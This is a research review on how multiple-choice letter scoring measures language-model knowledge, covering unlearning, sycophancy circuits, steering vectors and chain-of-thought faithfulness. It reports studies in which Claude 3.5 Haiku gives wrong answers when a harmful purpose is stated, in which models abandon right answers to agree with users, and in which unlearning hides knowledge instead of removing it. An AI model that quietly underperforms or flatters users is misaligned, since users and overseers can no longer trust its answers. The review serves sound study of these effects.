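On OpenBookQA, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by one point when scored by text and by 36 points when scored by letter. If the extra training had mainly taught InstructGPT science, the text score should have risen more. GPT-3 probably had much of the relevant knowledge but couldn't express it as a letter. Some of the letter-score gain may also come from comparing the options, which a model can do only when the prompt shows them.

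Robinson and colleagues suggest that models learn symbol binding from code because programs constantly use symbols to refer to items in lists and dictionaries. But training on code can't be enough by itself, because CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, was not notably more consistent than GPT-2.

Lieberum and colleagues found a similar split between sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU:

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by option text |
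|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

On their word-fragment task, which requires no knowledge, only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance. The smaller models' average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the right letter) was ln 4, or about 1.39, the same as for a model that gives each letter a probability of 25%. A model that strongly favoured A whatever the question would have had a higher loss. The smaller models had therefore learned that the answer should be A, B, C or D, but could not identify which was right.

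Symbol binding explains only part of the difference between the 7-billion and 70-billion models. If we apply the usual correction for guessing to the text scores, the smaller model answered about 9% of the questions correctly without guessing, and the larger one about 53%. Most of the difference between the models is probably due to missing knowledge, unless scoring by text badly underestimates the smaller model's knowledge.

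Text scores can be too low. In *OLMES*, which proposes a standard for evaluating models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared letter and text scores for 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance by letter but above chance by text. Llama 3 70B, the strongest model, scored 93.7% by letter but only 69.0% by text. OLMES therefore uses both methods and reports the higher score for each model and test.

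Small models can learn to answer with letters. Lieberum and colleagues think that only the largest Chinchilla could do so because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard. Results from later models support this explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 1.5B, about a fifth the size of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, scored more than 20 points above chance on MMLU, HellaSwag and their colour-copying task.

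### When letter answering appears in training

The colour task gives the clearest examples of binding failure. Some models that always wrote the right colour when shown no options often chose the wrong letter when options were listed.

The base Olmo 7B's accuracy on this task jumped between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the right letter usually ranked first, but by a margin so small that a modest letter bias could reverse it. It took much more training before the right letter received nearly all the probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that these small margins may be why small edits to a model's weights, such as those Li and Gao made to GPT-2, can reduce the bias so much.

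Gu and colleagues tested an earlier version of Olmo 7B on MMLU throughout training. Its letter accuracy stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its text accuracy had already risen above chance. Letter accuracy later overtook text accuracy. A researcher who tested an early checkpoint only by letter would have concluded that the model had learned nothing relevant to MMLU.

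Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked individual facts as well as overall accuracy. They tested 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in training on 230 facts, such as the capital of France. They asked about each fact in six formats, including multiple choice, where they labelled the options with numbers instead of letters. They counted a format as learned once the model could reliably retrieve at least a quarter of the facts in it:

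| Format | Training steps when learned |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 |
| Choosing the right option | 99,000 |
| Choosing the wrong option | 868,000 |

A sixth format, judging whether a statement was true, came later still.

These dates depend on a strict definition of "reliably", which required the right number to have an average probability above 70% on four-option questions. A model that usually ranked the right number first, but gave it a probability of only about 50%, would not have met this threshold.

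Elhelo and colleagues then tested whether each fact became available in all formats together. A model that can retrieve a fact in one format and has learned a second format should be able to retrieve the fact in both. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the model still couldn't do this by the expected point. Multiple choice had the lowest failure rate, with 28% of the facts tested appearing late or never.

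Neither missing knowledge nor an inability to link options to their labels explains that 28%, because the model could retrieve the fact in another format and could answer other multiple-choice questions. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models store facts partly by format. Some of these facts may have fallen short of the 70% threshold, though the overall rate of late or missing facts stayed near 50% when the researchers loosened or tightened it.

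Retrieval also often failed in the other direction. Facts that first became available in one of the two choice formats became available on time in the sentence-completion, blank-filling and open-question formats in at most 42% of cases. This fits the earlier evidence that recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

### When a stated purpose changes the answer

Goel and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each. It answered every one correctly, so it could clearly link options to letters. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129).

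Guessing between two options would give 50% accuracy, so these letters alone are no evidence that Haiku knew any of the answers. If Haiku had withheld every right answer by choosing the wrong option, its accuracy would have been close to zero. It may have withheld the answer to about half the questions, or the statement may have made its choices close to random.

Goel and colleagues considered three explanations:

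1. The harmful purpose changed which option the model represented as correct.
2. Attention heads still selected the right option, but a later part of the network reversed the choice.
3. Signals related to refusal stopped those heads from selecting the right option.

To test the first, they used the "correct answer" feature that Kamath and colleagues had found in the same model, and added up its activity over the tokens of each option. The harmful purpose reduced the feature's activity on the right option, but it was still more active there than on the wrong option in about 93% of cases. If that figure covers all 129 questions, the feature was more active on the wrong option in about nine of them. Haiku gave the wrong letter on 67 questions. Even if those included all nine, the feature was more active on the right option in at least 58 of the 67.

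The second explanation failed because the heads that normally attend to the right option now often attended slightly more to the wrong one, so there was no correct choice for a later part of the network to reverse. Suppressing a single feature associated with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%, which supports the third explanation. This figure is separate from the 93% for the "correct answer" feature.

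The base model, which hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant, still scored 100% when the prompt stated a harmful purpose. The later training must therefore have made the model sensitive to such statements, but Goel and colleagues don't know whether it created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. They call the work preliminary. They haven't explained the cases where the feature favoured the wrong option, and their features don't capture some of the relevant signals in the model's state.

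### What does it mean to say that the model knows?

Goel and colleagues treat the "correct answer" feature as a proxy for what the model believes, and conclude that Haiku knows which option is correct when it gives the wrong letter. Haiku's answers alone support part of this conclusion. It chose the right option on all 129 questions when nobody mentioned a harmful purpose, which is good evidence that it could at least recognise the answers. The feature adds evidence that the model still distinguished the right option from the wrong one while giving the wrong letter.

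However, "correct answer" is the researchers' interpretation of the feature. A feature that marked whichever option the model was about to choose would look the same on ordinary questions that the model gets right. The harmful-purpose experiment makes this alternative unlikely, because the feature usually favoured the right option even when Haiku chose the other one.

But the experiment can't distinguish between the true answer and the answer Haiku would normally give. The two were the same for all 129 questions, because Haiku got every one right without the added statement. Questions that Haiku normally gets wrong would help separate them. If the feature favoured the true answer on those, it would be tracking something that doesn't show up in Haiku's usual answers. If it favoured Haiku's usual mistake, a better label for the feature would be "the answer the model would normally give".

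The researchers summed the feature's activity over each option's tokens, so longer options could get higher totals just because they had more tokens. If the right options tended to be longer, this would exaggerate how well the feature identifies them.

Under either label, the wrong letters didn't come from missing knowledge or from a failure to bind symbols. The label would matter more for other influences on the letter, such as a user's stated opinion or a misleading passage, because these might change what the model represents as true as well as what it answers.

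### Models trained to forget

Some researchers train models to forget facts, for example to protect people's privacy, and must then show that the knowledge is gone. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) tested whether the result depends on how they question the model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to forget people described on Wikipedia, two at a time, and averaged the results over five pairs.

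They compared two main methods. WHP+ trains the model on passages about other people in which the target's name replaces theirs, so that the model learns false facts about the target. The researchers' own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to give every answer letter the same probability on questions about the target. The results were:

| Model | Overlap between open answers and the true answer | Open questions refused | Accuracy by letter, five options |
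|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0% | 0% | 74.3% |
| After WHP+ | 21.0% | 9.2% | 36.7% |
| After DF-MCQ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.9% |

After unlearning with WHP+, the model usually gave false answers to open questions. For instance, it said the Italian writer Benedetto Varchi was born in New York. But it still chose the right letter on 36.7% of multiple-choice questions, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Sun, Manakul and colleagues conclude that WHP+ hides knowledge instead of removing it.

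The average overstates how general this was. For one pair of people, letter accuracy rose from 49% to 72% after the model was trained to forget them. For the other four pairs, it averaged 28%, not far above chance. The table also can't show which format retained more knowledge, because overlap measures only how much of the true answer's wording appears in the reply. A wrong reply can earn some overlap by repeating words from the question.

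The DF-MCQ model's 18.9% isn't strong evidence that the knowledge is gone, since the method directly trains the model to make the letters equally likely. The refusals are more informative because the training questions were all multiple choice, but the researchers had adjusted the strength of the training until the model began to refuse.

They also asked yes-or-no questions about the same people, using a prompt that required the DF-MCQ model to answer. It answered yes to 77.6% of the questions where yes was correct, and to 58% and 66% of the questions in two sets where no was correct. Its answers therefore still distinguished true from false to some extent, although yes was correct for only 23 questions. The researchers suggest the model may have used cues such as the nationality implied by a person's name. The WHP+ model answered yes to every question about the target people, so this test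 gave no evidence that it retained any information about them, even though it had chosen the right letter more often than chance.

Other studies of forgetting also found that results depend on format. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that existing methods rely heavily on the format of their training data and don't carry over well to other formats. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), training models to forget scientific claims caused fewer errors on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions than on true-or-false ones. Recognition being easier than recall can't fully explain this, because filling in a blank requires the model to produce the answer. On claims the models were supposed to keep, performance fell most on fill-in-the-blank questions and least on multiple-choice ones.

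In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a model could seem to have forgotten something or not on the same questions, depending on whether they scored its letters, the option texts or the answers it generated.

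## Do findings made with letters hold for free-form answers?

Most people who ask a model which planet has the shortest year don't give it a list of options. A finding about how a model chooses the letter A for Mercury applies to their questions only if the same parts of the network play a similar role when the model writes "Mercury" without a list.

Researchers can test this by finding the important parts of the model using letters, then intervening on those same parts while the model answers without options. Some studies do only the first step.

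### Why models agree with a user's wrong opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, took both. They studied why a model abandons a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used MMLU questions on science, medicine and engineering. Each question came in three versions, which would look like this for the planet question:

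| Version | What changes | Letter given | Planet chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | A | Mercury |
| Opinion | The user adds "I believe the answer is (B)" | B | Venus |
| Label swap | Mercury gets the letter B and Venus gets A | B | Mercury |

The opinion and the label swap both change the model's letter from A to B, but only the opinion changes its choice of planet. Comparing the two should therefore separate the parts of the model that respond to the opinion from those that produce a letter.

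The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly both in their original form and after every swap of the right option's letter or text with another option's. At least one wrong opinion changed Llama's answer from right to wrong on 32.8% of these questions, and the experiments used those cases.

They copied the state at the last position from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far the original letter recovered. In the run with the label swap, copying had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. In the run with the opinion, the effect began to grow around layer 12. Information that depends on the opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before the letter does.

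Chen and colleagues call the later step "answer retrieval", but the label swap can't show when the model chose Mercury. Patching traces only what differs between runs, and the model chose Mercury in both. The letter becomes available at layer 17, but the model may have chosen the option earlier.

So the signal between layers 12 and 16 either reflects the user's opinion or shows that the model has already switched to Venus. Experiments on individual heads favour the first explanation. Some early heads mattered only when the user gave an opinion, while the important late heads mattered in both comparisons. Probes could read the user's wrong answer from the early heads' outputs, but they couldn't read the right answer well from the same heads in the plain run. If these heads carried the model's own choice, the right answer should have been readable then too.

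Changing the early heads also changed the model's behaviour. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the four strongest heads with their values from the plain run, Llama gave the user's wrong answer on 13.5% of the questions instead of all of them. Switching off a single head restored the right answer on up to 44% of these questions and lost at most 6% of the right answers in the plain version. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads, and replacing the outputs of ten heads left 18.6% and 23.0% of the wrong answers unchanged, respectively.

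### Testing the same heads without letters

For the free-form test, Chen and colleagues used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers and no options. The user's opinion was now a wrong answer in words, such as "Venus", which they took from the model's next-best guesses. They then patched individual heads again.

The early heads' effects on TriviaQA correlated at 0.85 with their effects on MMLU, and eight of the ten strongest heads were the same. Llama has 544 heads in the relevant layers, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. This overlap is better evidence than the correlation, which a few strong heads could produce alone. Together, the two results make a good case that these heads carry the opinion whether or not it is given as a letter.

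Chen and colleagues' test was only partly free-form. They selected questions by the whole answer the model wrote, but they measured each head's effect on the logits of two first tokens, one from the right answer and one from the user's wrong answer, so they had to leave out questions where both answers began with the same token. The result therefore extends from letters to the first token of a short answer, but longer answers remain untested. They report the effects of switching heads off only for MMLU, so we don't know how many wrong trivia answers that would prevent.

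It is less clear whether the late heads transfer to free-form answers. A trivia question has no labels to swap, and the researchers don't compare the late heads' effects across the two datasets as they do for the early ones. They did test the late heads on TriviaQA by copying a head's output from one question into an unrelated one. For example, if the user had suggested Venus in the first question and Brahms in the second, copying a late head's output would make "Venus" substantially more likely as an answer to the second. Copying an early head's output had about a fifth of the effect.

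The late heads can therefore carry an answer in words as well as a letter. But the user had written "Venus" in the first prompt, so these heads could have copied it from there, much as they might copy a letter from a list of options. The experiment doesn't show whether they take part when a model recalls an answer, such as "Mercury", that isn't in the prompt.

The early heads' weak effect suggests that they carry a reference, something like "the answer the user named", which later heads have to look up. A reference of this kind wouldn't need to contain a letter, which could explain why the early heads transferred so well. Other changes to the prompt in Llama support this:

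| How the user influences the model | Correlation of early heads' effects | Shared heads in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to a trivia question | 0.85 | 8 |
| Names a wrong letter after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes the wrong option without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Asks "Are you sure?" without naming an answer | 0.27 | 4 |

The first three rows compare each setting with the original experiment, and the last row compares its setting with a user who names a wrong answer. Removing the letters changed the important heads much less than removing the user's suggestion did. When the user only expressed doubt, several of the heads involved seemed to suppress the model's first answer. A researcher generalising from the original experiment has more reason to worry about the kind of pressure than about the answer format.

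Chen and colleagues also compared instruction-tuned Llama with its base version. The ten strongest late heads had almost the same average effect in both models, but the ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect in the tuned model. Instruction tuning apparently made the model more responsive to a stated opinion but barely changed how it produces the answer letter.

### Circuits that fail on a reworded task

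Other evidence gives less reason to expect transfer. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. Their four tasks included addition and "entity binding", where a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in a given box. Entity binding resembles linking an option to its letter.

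They scored each connection between parts of a model by its effect on the answer, kept the top 5% and measured how much of the model's behaviour the resulting circuit reproduced:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything replaced) / (full model's score − score with everything replaced)

Here the score is a logit difference, and "everything replaced" means all the parts take their values from a different prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

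The versions differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. Across three models, each circuit worked on the other's version in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Some of these failures may be small, because Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than the estimated noise as a failure. Others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

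None of the versions replaced letters with free-form answers, so this is indirect evidence about transfer between the two. But if moving the right item down a list can break a circuit, removing the list could plausibly break it too. Transfer also depended on the task. All nine pairs transferred in both directions when the task was to complete a repeated sequence, but only 3 of 21 did when it was to work out who received an object in a sentence about two or more people.

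These failures don't contradict Chen's result. Chen and colleagues asked whether the same individual heads mattered in both formats, whereas Rai and colleagues asked whether a circuit could perform the task by itself. A head could keep its role when the format changes, even if its circuit fails because another component is missing.

If researchers pooled multiple-choice and free-form questions and found one circuit for both, that wouldn't prove that the two formats share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues show why, using addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit found on addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. Yet a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Only 28% of its connections belonged to both of the separate circuits, and most of the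 rest belonged to one or the other. The search had combined two mechanisms, which the high faithfulness scores did not reveal.

### Turning a completion into a question

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reworded the prompts from an earlier experiment on how models handle a conflict between a learned fact and a false statement in the prompt. The original prompts gave the false statement, then repeated it without its last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could continue with "Apple" or copy "Google". The new prompts replaced the repeated sentence with a question: "What company developed iPhone? Answer:".

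The earlier study had identified two heads in GPT-2 small that seemed to hold back the copied word. Dotsinski and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to that word by five. Calculated as a share of all prompts, the results were:

| Prompt | Fact | False word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Completion, attention increased | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Question | 50% | 50% | 0% |
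| Question, attention increased | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The zeros in the last column appear because the researchers had removed prompts where the model gave neither word. The two sets of prompts also weren't identical, but the difference between 5% and 50% is too large for that to explain. Asking a question increased factual answers about as much as the intervention did.

The heads suppressed the false word in both formats, but the benefit for factual answers was smaller with questions. When GPT-2 stopped giving the false word, it nearly always gave the fact instead on completions, but usually gave some other word on questions. The paper's figure of 94% factual answers in the last row excludes prompts where GPT-2 gave neither the fact nor the false word.

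The competition between the fact and the false word looked similar in both formats for GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the false word's logit was lower with questions. All of these prompts ended in a single scored word, and none used letters. Even so, the results show that a finding about a head can hold across formats while its practical effect changes a good deal.

Increasing the two heads' attention made facts win in only three categories of prompt, mostly to do with cars, computers and telecommunications. In the car and computer prompts, the product's name usually contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator", so GPT-2 could find it in the prompt. Multiple-choice questions always contain the answer, so an intervention that works on them might also fail when the model has to recall the answer.

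### Neurons located through multiple choice

Long answers are a problem for methods that trace a single output token. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) deals with this by turning the question into multiple choice. Its method, QRNCA, uses answers to other questions in the same field as wrong options and instructs the model to give only a letter. It then looks for the neurons (individual units inside the MLPs) that affect the right letter's probability.

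To score a neuron, the method raises its activity from zero to its actual value in 16 steps and adds up the effect on the right letter. A neuron that always promotes the letter B would score well whenever B was right, so the method has several safeguards against this. It uses three prompt templates and shuffles the options. It also reduces the scores of neurons that turn up for many questions:

final score = effect on the right letter × log(number of questions / (number of questions where the neuron turns up + 1))

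With 500 questions and natural logarithms, the method multiplies a neuron's score by 4.6 if the neuron appears for 4 of the questions, and by 0.7 if it appears for 249. It also discards any neuron that appears for more than 30% of the questions. The researchers found that these common neurons promote punctuation, words such as "and", and the letters B and C.

The safeguards made a large difference. The researchers doubled the activity of the selected neurons in Llama-2-7B and measured the change in the right letter's probability on school science, mathematics and geography questions:

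| Neurons selected by | Change on the target question | Change on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the letter only | +2,404% | +983% |
| Reduced scores for shared neurons | +919% | +328% |
| Reduced scores, common neurons discarded | +77% | +18% |

Questions where the right letter started with a tiny probability may inflate the average percentages. Still, most of the original effect came from neurons that also raised the right letter's probability on unrelated questions. These neurons may help the model produce any letter or answer any multiple-choice question. The remaining neurons are more specific to the question, but their effect is much smaller.

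The results were more specific to the target question for facts such as a politician's birthplace, which the researchers tested in six languages. Doubling the selected neurons raised the right letter's probability by 249% on the target question and by 7% on unrelated ones.

Despite the title, all of these tests used multiple choice. So did the paper's "knowledge editing" test, in which changing the neurons' activity turned right answers into wrong ones, or the reverse, in 13% to 25% of cases. A model that switches from the letter for the right birthplace to the letter for a wrong one might still write the right birthplace when asked without options. To find out, researchers could silence the same neurons, ask the original question and grade the whole answer, with unrelated questions as a control.

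*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) looks for neurons that help or hinder a whole task. It turns four tasks into four-option questions: naming an entity's type, identifying phrases, judging sentiment and common-sense reasoning. Its method, NeuronLLM, makes three shuffled copies of each question and scores each neuron by its effect on the correct letter's share of the total probability given to the four letters.

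Li, Pang and colleagues count a question as understood if the model answers at least two of its three copies correctly. When they silenced the good neurons and doubled the bad ones in Llama-2-7B, changing only 100 neurons, the share of questions understood fell from 50% to about 17% on average. A model that guessed at random would pass 16% of the questions. The score would fall this far if the model had lost its grasp of the tasks, but also if it could no longer connect its choice to a letter.

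Changing 100 neurons that the method had selected for more than one task reduced the number of questions the model understood by 43% on average. Li, Pang and colleagues take these neurons as a sign of abilities that different language tasks share. But all four tasks also used the same lettered format, so the neurons may instead help the model match options to letters. Shuffling the options doesn't filter out neurons that do this for any option. Asking the model to judge sentiment in its own words after the same intervention would help distinguish between these explanations.

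### When a neuron matters but carries no answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides a way to detect such general-purpose neurons. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected the 12 neurons whose removal most reduced the right letter's lead. Setting them to zero cut the lead by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Setting the same neurons to zero on ten new questions cut the lead by 24%.

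The model depended on the neurons' signal, but Yavuz could detect nothing in it about Paris or Stockholm, although these results would usually count as good evidence that the neurons help the model answer questions about capitals. Their activity was nearly constant from one question to the next. When he gave the neurons the values they had on a different capital question, the lead hardly changed, even if that question had a different right letter.

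He then studied free-form questions that need two steps, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. He again selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero, this time in Qwen3-1.7B. Replacing their values with those from an unrelated question did about as much damage as zeroing them, so these neurons did depend on the content of the question.

In a second version of the free-form experiment, he selected neurons by copying their activity from a question about the first step alone. When he changed 12 neurons this way, Qwen and Llama-3.2-1B each began their answers with the intermediate step, such as "France", in 9 of 11 cases, and Gemma-3-1B did so in 8 of 10. Changing random neurons never had this effect. Part of the effect was general disruption, since copying values from a different two-step question also greatly reduced the right answer's lead.

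Yavuz's letter and free-form experiments used different questions and models, so they don't prove that the format caused the difference. They do suggest a check that takes little compute for studies such as QRNCA and NeuronLLM, which is to replace a neuron's value with its value from another question. If the answer stays the same whichever other question the value comes from, the neuron probably doesn't hold the relevant knowledge, however much damage removing it does.

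The effects of neurons can also be tested on open-ended text. *CRANE* (2026) switched off neurons associated with particular languages in Llama-2-7B, and the model got worse at the target language when generating open-ended text. Neurons identified in the base model also affected the chat model, both in open-ended text and on tests of language understanding. The paper treats the base model's open-ended results as supporting evidence because such text is hard to score consistently. A whole language may also be easier to disrupt than a single fact.

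### Steering vectors built from A and B

Researchers use steering vectors to change traits such as a model's truthfulness or its tendency to flatter. They often build these vectors from multiple-choice questions, with a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Each question has two options, only one of which shows the trait. A question might quote a statement about working in secret and ask whether the model would say it, with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B.

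The researcher runs the question once with each letter filled in as the answer and records the residual stream at the letter. The steering vector is the average difference:

vector = average of (state at the letter for the trait − state at the other letter)

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to its state while it answers. If the option with the trait were always A, the vector would also contain the difference between the letters A and B. The usual precaution is to make it A in half the questions and B in the other half. If *t* is the trait's contribution and *l* is the letter's, then

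½(t + l) + ½(t − l) = t

and the letter cancels out.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that balancing the letters isn't enough. They built vectors for 40 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, balancing the letters each time. They then applied each vector at seven multiples from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the logit difference between the trait's letter and the other letter rose with the multiple.

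For many datasets, the slope depended on which letter labelled the trait. Suppose it is 1.5 when the trait is A and −0.5 when it is B. The vector then pushes the model the wrong way on half the questions, even though the average slope of 0.5 makes it look effective. Tan and colleagues found several datasets where almost half of the questions moved in the wrong direction. The letter, or whether the trait's option was "Yes" or "No", explained much of the variation in some of these datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

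Tan and colleagues found that steering works better for one answer letter than for the other. Correcting for ordinary letter bias doesn't fix this, because a constant lean towards A adds the same amount to the logit difference at every steering strength and so doesn't change the slope. The favoured letter was B in a dataset about accepting new goals and A in one about self-awareness.

This makes it hard to predict how a vector will behave in free-form text. A vector that works mainly by favouring one letter may have little effect when there are no letters to choose from. But a vector with a weak average effect on letters could work better in open text, where a bias towards one letter can't affect the answer.

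Tan and colleagues tested whether steering vectors carry over to other prompts, such as ones that tell the model to show the trait or its opposite. The correlation between a dataset's average slope under the original prompt and its average slope under the new ones was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. However, the new prompts still had lettered options. Tan and colleagues justify this format by citing earlier work, which found that steering's effects on multiple-choice answers generally correlated with its effects on open-ended ones, and they list their reliance on multiple choice as a limitation.

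### Steering in open text

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that researchers should test steering in the setting where they plan to use it. They took a CAA vector meant to make Llama-2-7B-Chat corrigible, or willing to let people change it. They told the model to resist any change, then asked whether it would authorise an update that made its tone more formal. The steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when the prompt listed answer options, but in a free-form reply it said that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

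That is one prompt and one randomly sampled reply to each version, and another of their examples shows that a single reply can mislead. They steered the model to be short-sighted, told it to be far-sighted, and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The reply began "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", and the model continued with "latter option", which made it look as if steering had failed.

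The steering vector did change the probabilities of the next word. "Latter" had 39%, but "immediate" also had 39%, and "shorter" and "short" together had another 16%. None of these three short-sighted words was among the ten most likely without steering. A different random sample could therefore have shown the change. The same might be true of the corrigibility example, for which the paper reports no probabilities.

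For a broader test, Pres and colleagues used 50 open-ended prompts for each behaviour. GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each prompt, one that showed the behaviour and one that didn't, and the researchers measured how steering changed their log-likelihoods after rescaling. They focused on the cases where the unsteered model leaned least towards the behaviour. For half of the continuations, the average changes were:

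| Vector | Rise for text with the behaviour | Fall for text without it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, by another method (ITI) | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Truthfulness, by reversing a CAA hallucination vector | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Hallucination, by CAA | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Corrigibility, by CAA | −0.001 | 0.04 |
| Short-sightedness, by CAA | −0.03 | 0.05 |

The CAA vectors come from lettered questions, so their results test transfer more directly than those of ITI (inference-time intervention), which finds its direction by probing attention heads. The reversed hallucination vector is the clearest success. It made false continuations noticeably less likely and true ones slightly more likely. Pres and colleagues call it successful but describe the results for corrigibility and short-sightedness as mixed.

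Their judgement depends partly on what one wants from steering. The short-sightedness vector made both kinds of text less likely, but it had a larger effect on the far-sighted text, so the balance still moved in the intended direction. This would be a success if measured by the logit difference between A and B, which reflects only the balance. The two columns add up to a positive number in every row.

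However, the gain for corrigibility disappears when the comparison covers three-quarters of the continuations. The corrigible text then becomes less likely by 0.01 and the other text by only 0.003. The paper gives no margins of error, and differences this small could easily be noise. GPT-4's sentences may also be unlike anything Llama would write, so a change in their likelihood doesn't show how often the steered model would express the behaviour in its own replies.

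## What do letter scores show while a model reasons step by step?

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, sometimes thousands of tokens long. Most of the experiments so far read the letter scores of models that had to answer at once, but researchers can also stop a model partway through its reasoning, make it answer with a letter and read the scores there. If A is already far ahead after one sentence about planetary orbits, that lead would not alone show that the model had chosen Mercury or that the rest of the text made no difference.

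### Cutting the reasoning short

This method, forced answering, comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who call it early answering. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tests, and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the chain after some number of sentences, starting from none.
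2. Put the shortened chain back in the prompt and ask for the single most likely answer, with the reply prefilled as far as an open bracket.
3. Read the probabilities of the answer letters at the next token.
4. Repeat for every sentence, and check when the answer first matches the one the model gives after the full chain.

Suppose a researcher does this for the planet question and for a harder one, which asks how many Mercury years fit into one Neptune year. The options are 68, 165, 684 and 2,400, so the answer is C. The model's reasoning on the harder question has four sentences. The first gives the length of Mercury's year (88 days), the second gives Neptune's (about 60,190 days), the third divides one by the other, and the fourth names the letter. The invented results are:

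| Sentences kept | Planet question, share for A | Neptune question, share for C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 28% |
| 1 | 97% | 27% |
| 2 | 97% | 31% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% |

The first curve is flat, so the model would have given A wherever the researcher stopped it. The second curve jumps when the division appears. The last row means little for either question, because by then the letter is in the text and the model only has to repeat it.

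Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the forced answer matched the final one against the fraction of the reasoning kept, and summarised each test by the area over that curve. If every question behaved like the planet question, the area would be 0. If another letter always led until the third of four sentences, it would be about 0.6. Four of their eight tests show the range:

| Test | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
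|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science. On LogiQA it changed a fair number of answers but improved accuracy by only one point, so reasoning can change the letter a model picks without making it much more likely to be correct.

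Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. This would make sense if the larger model could answer more of the questions immediately.

Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is certain. They note that such reasoning can still be faithful, meaning it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A person who recognises at once that the answer is Mercury can still explain correctly why it has the shortest year.

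### Three readings of the same reasoning

The chains in that study averaged four sentences. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much longer ones from two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and the much harder GPQA-Diamond, and tried to predict the model's final letter from part of its reasoning in three ways:

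- For the forced answer, they closed the reasoning early, prefilled the start of the answer and applied a restricted softmax to the four letters.
- They trained an attention probe, which takes a weighted combination of the model's states at all the tokens so far and predicts the final letter from it. This requires no change to the text.
- They had a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial reasoning and name the letter the model seemed to be heading for, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. They told it not to solve the question itself.

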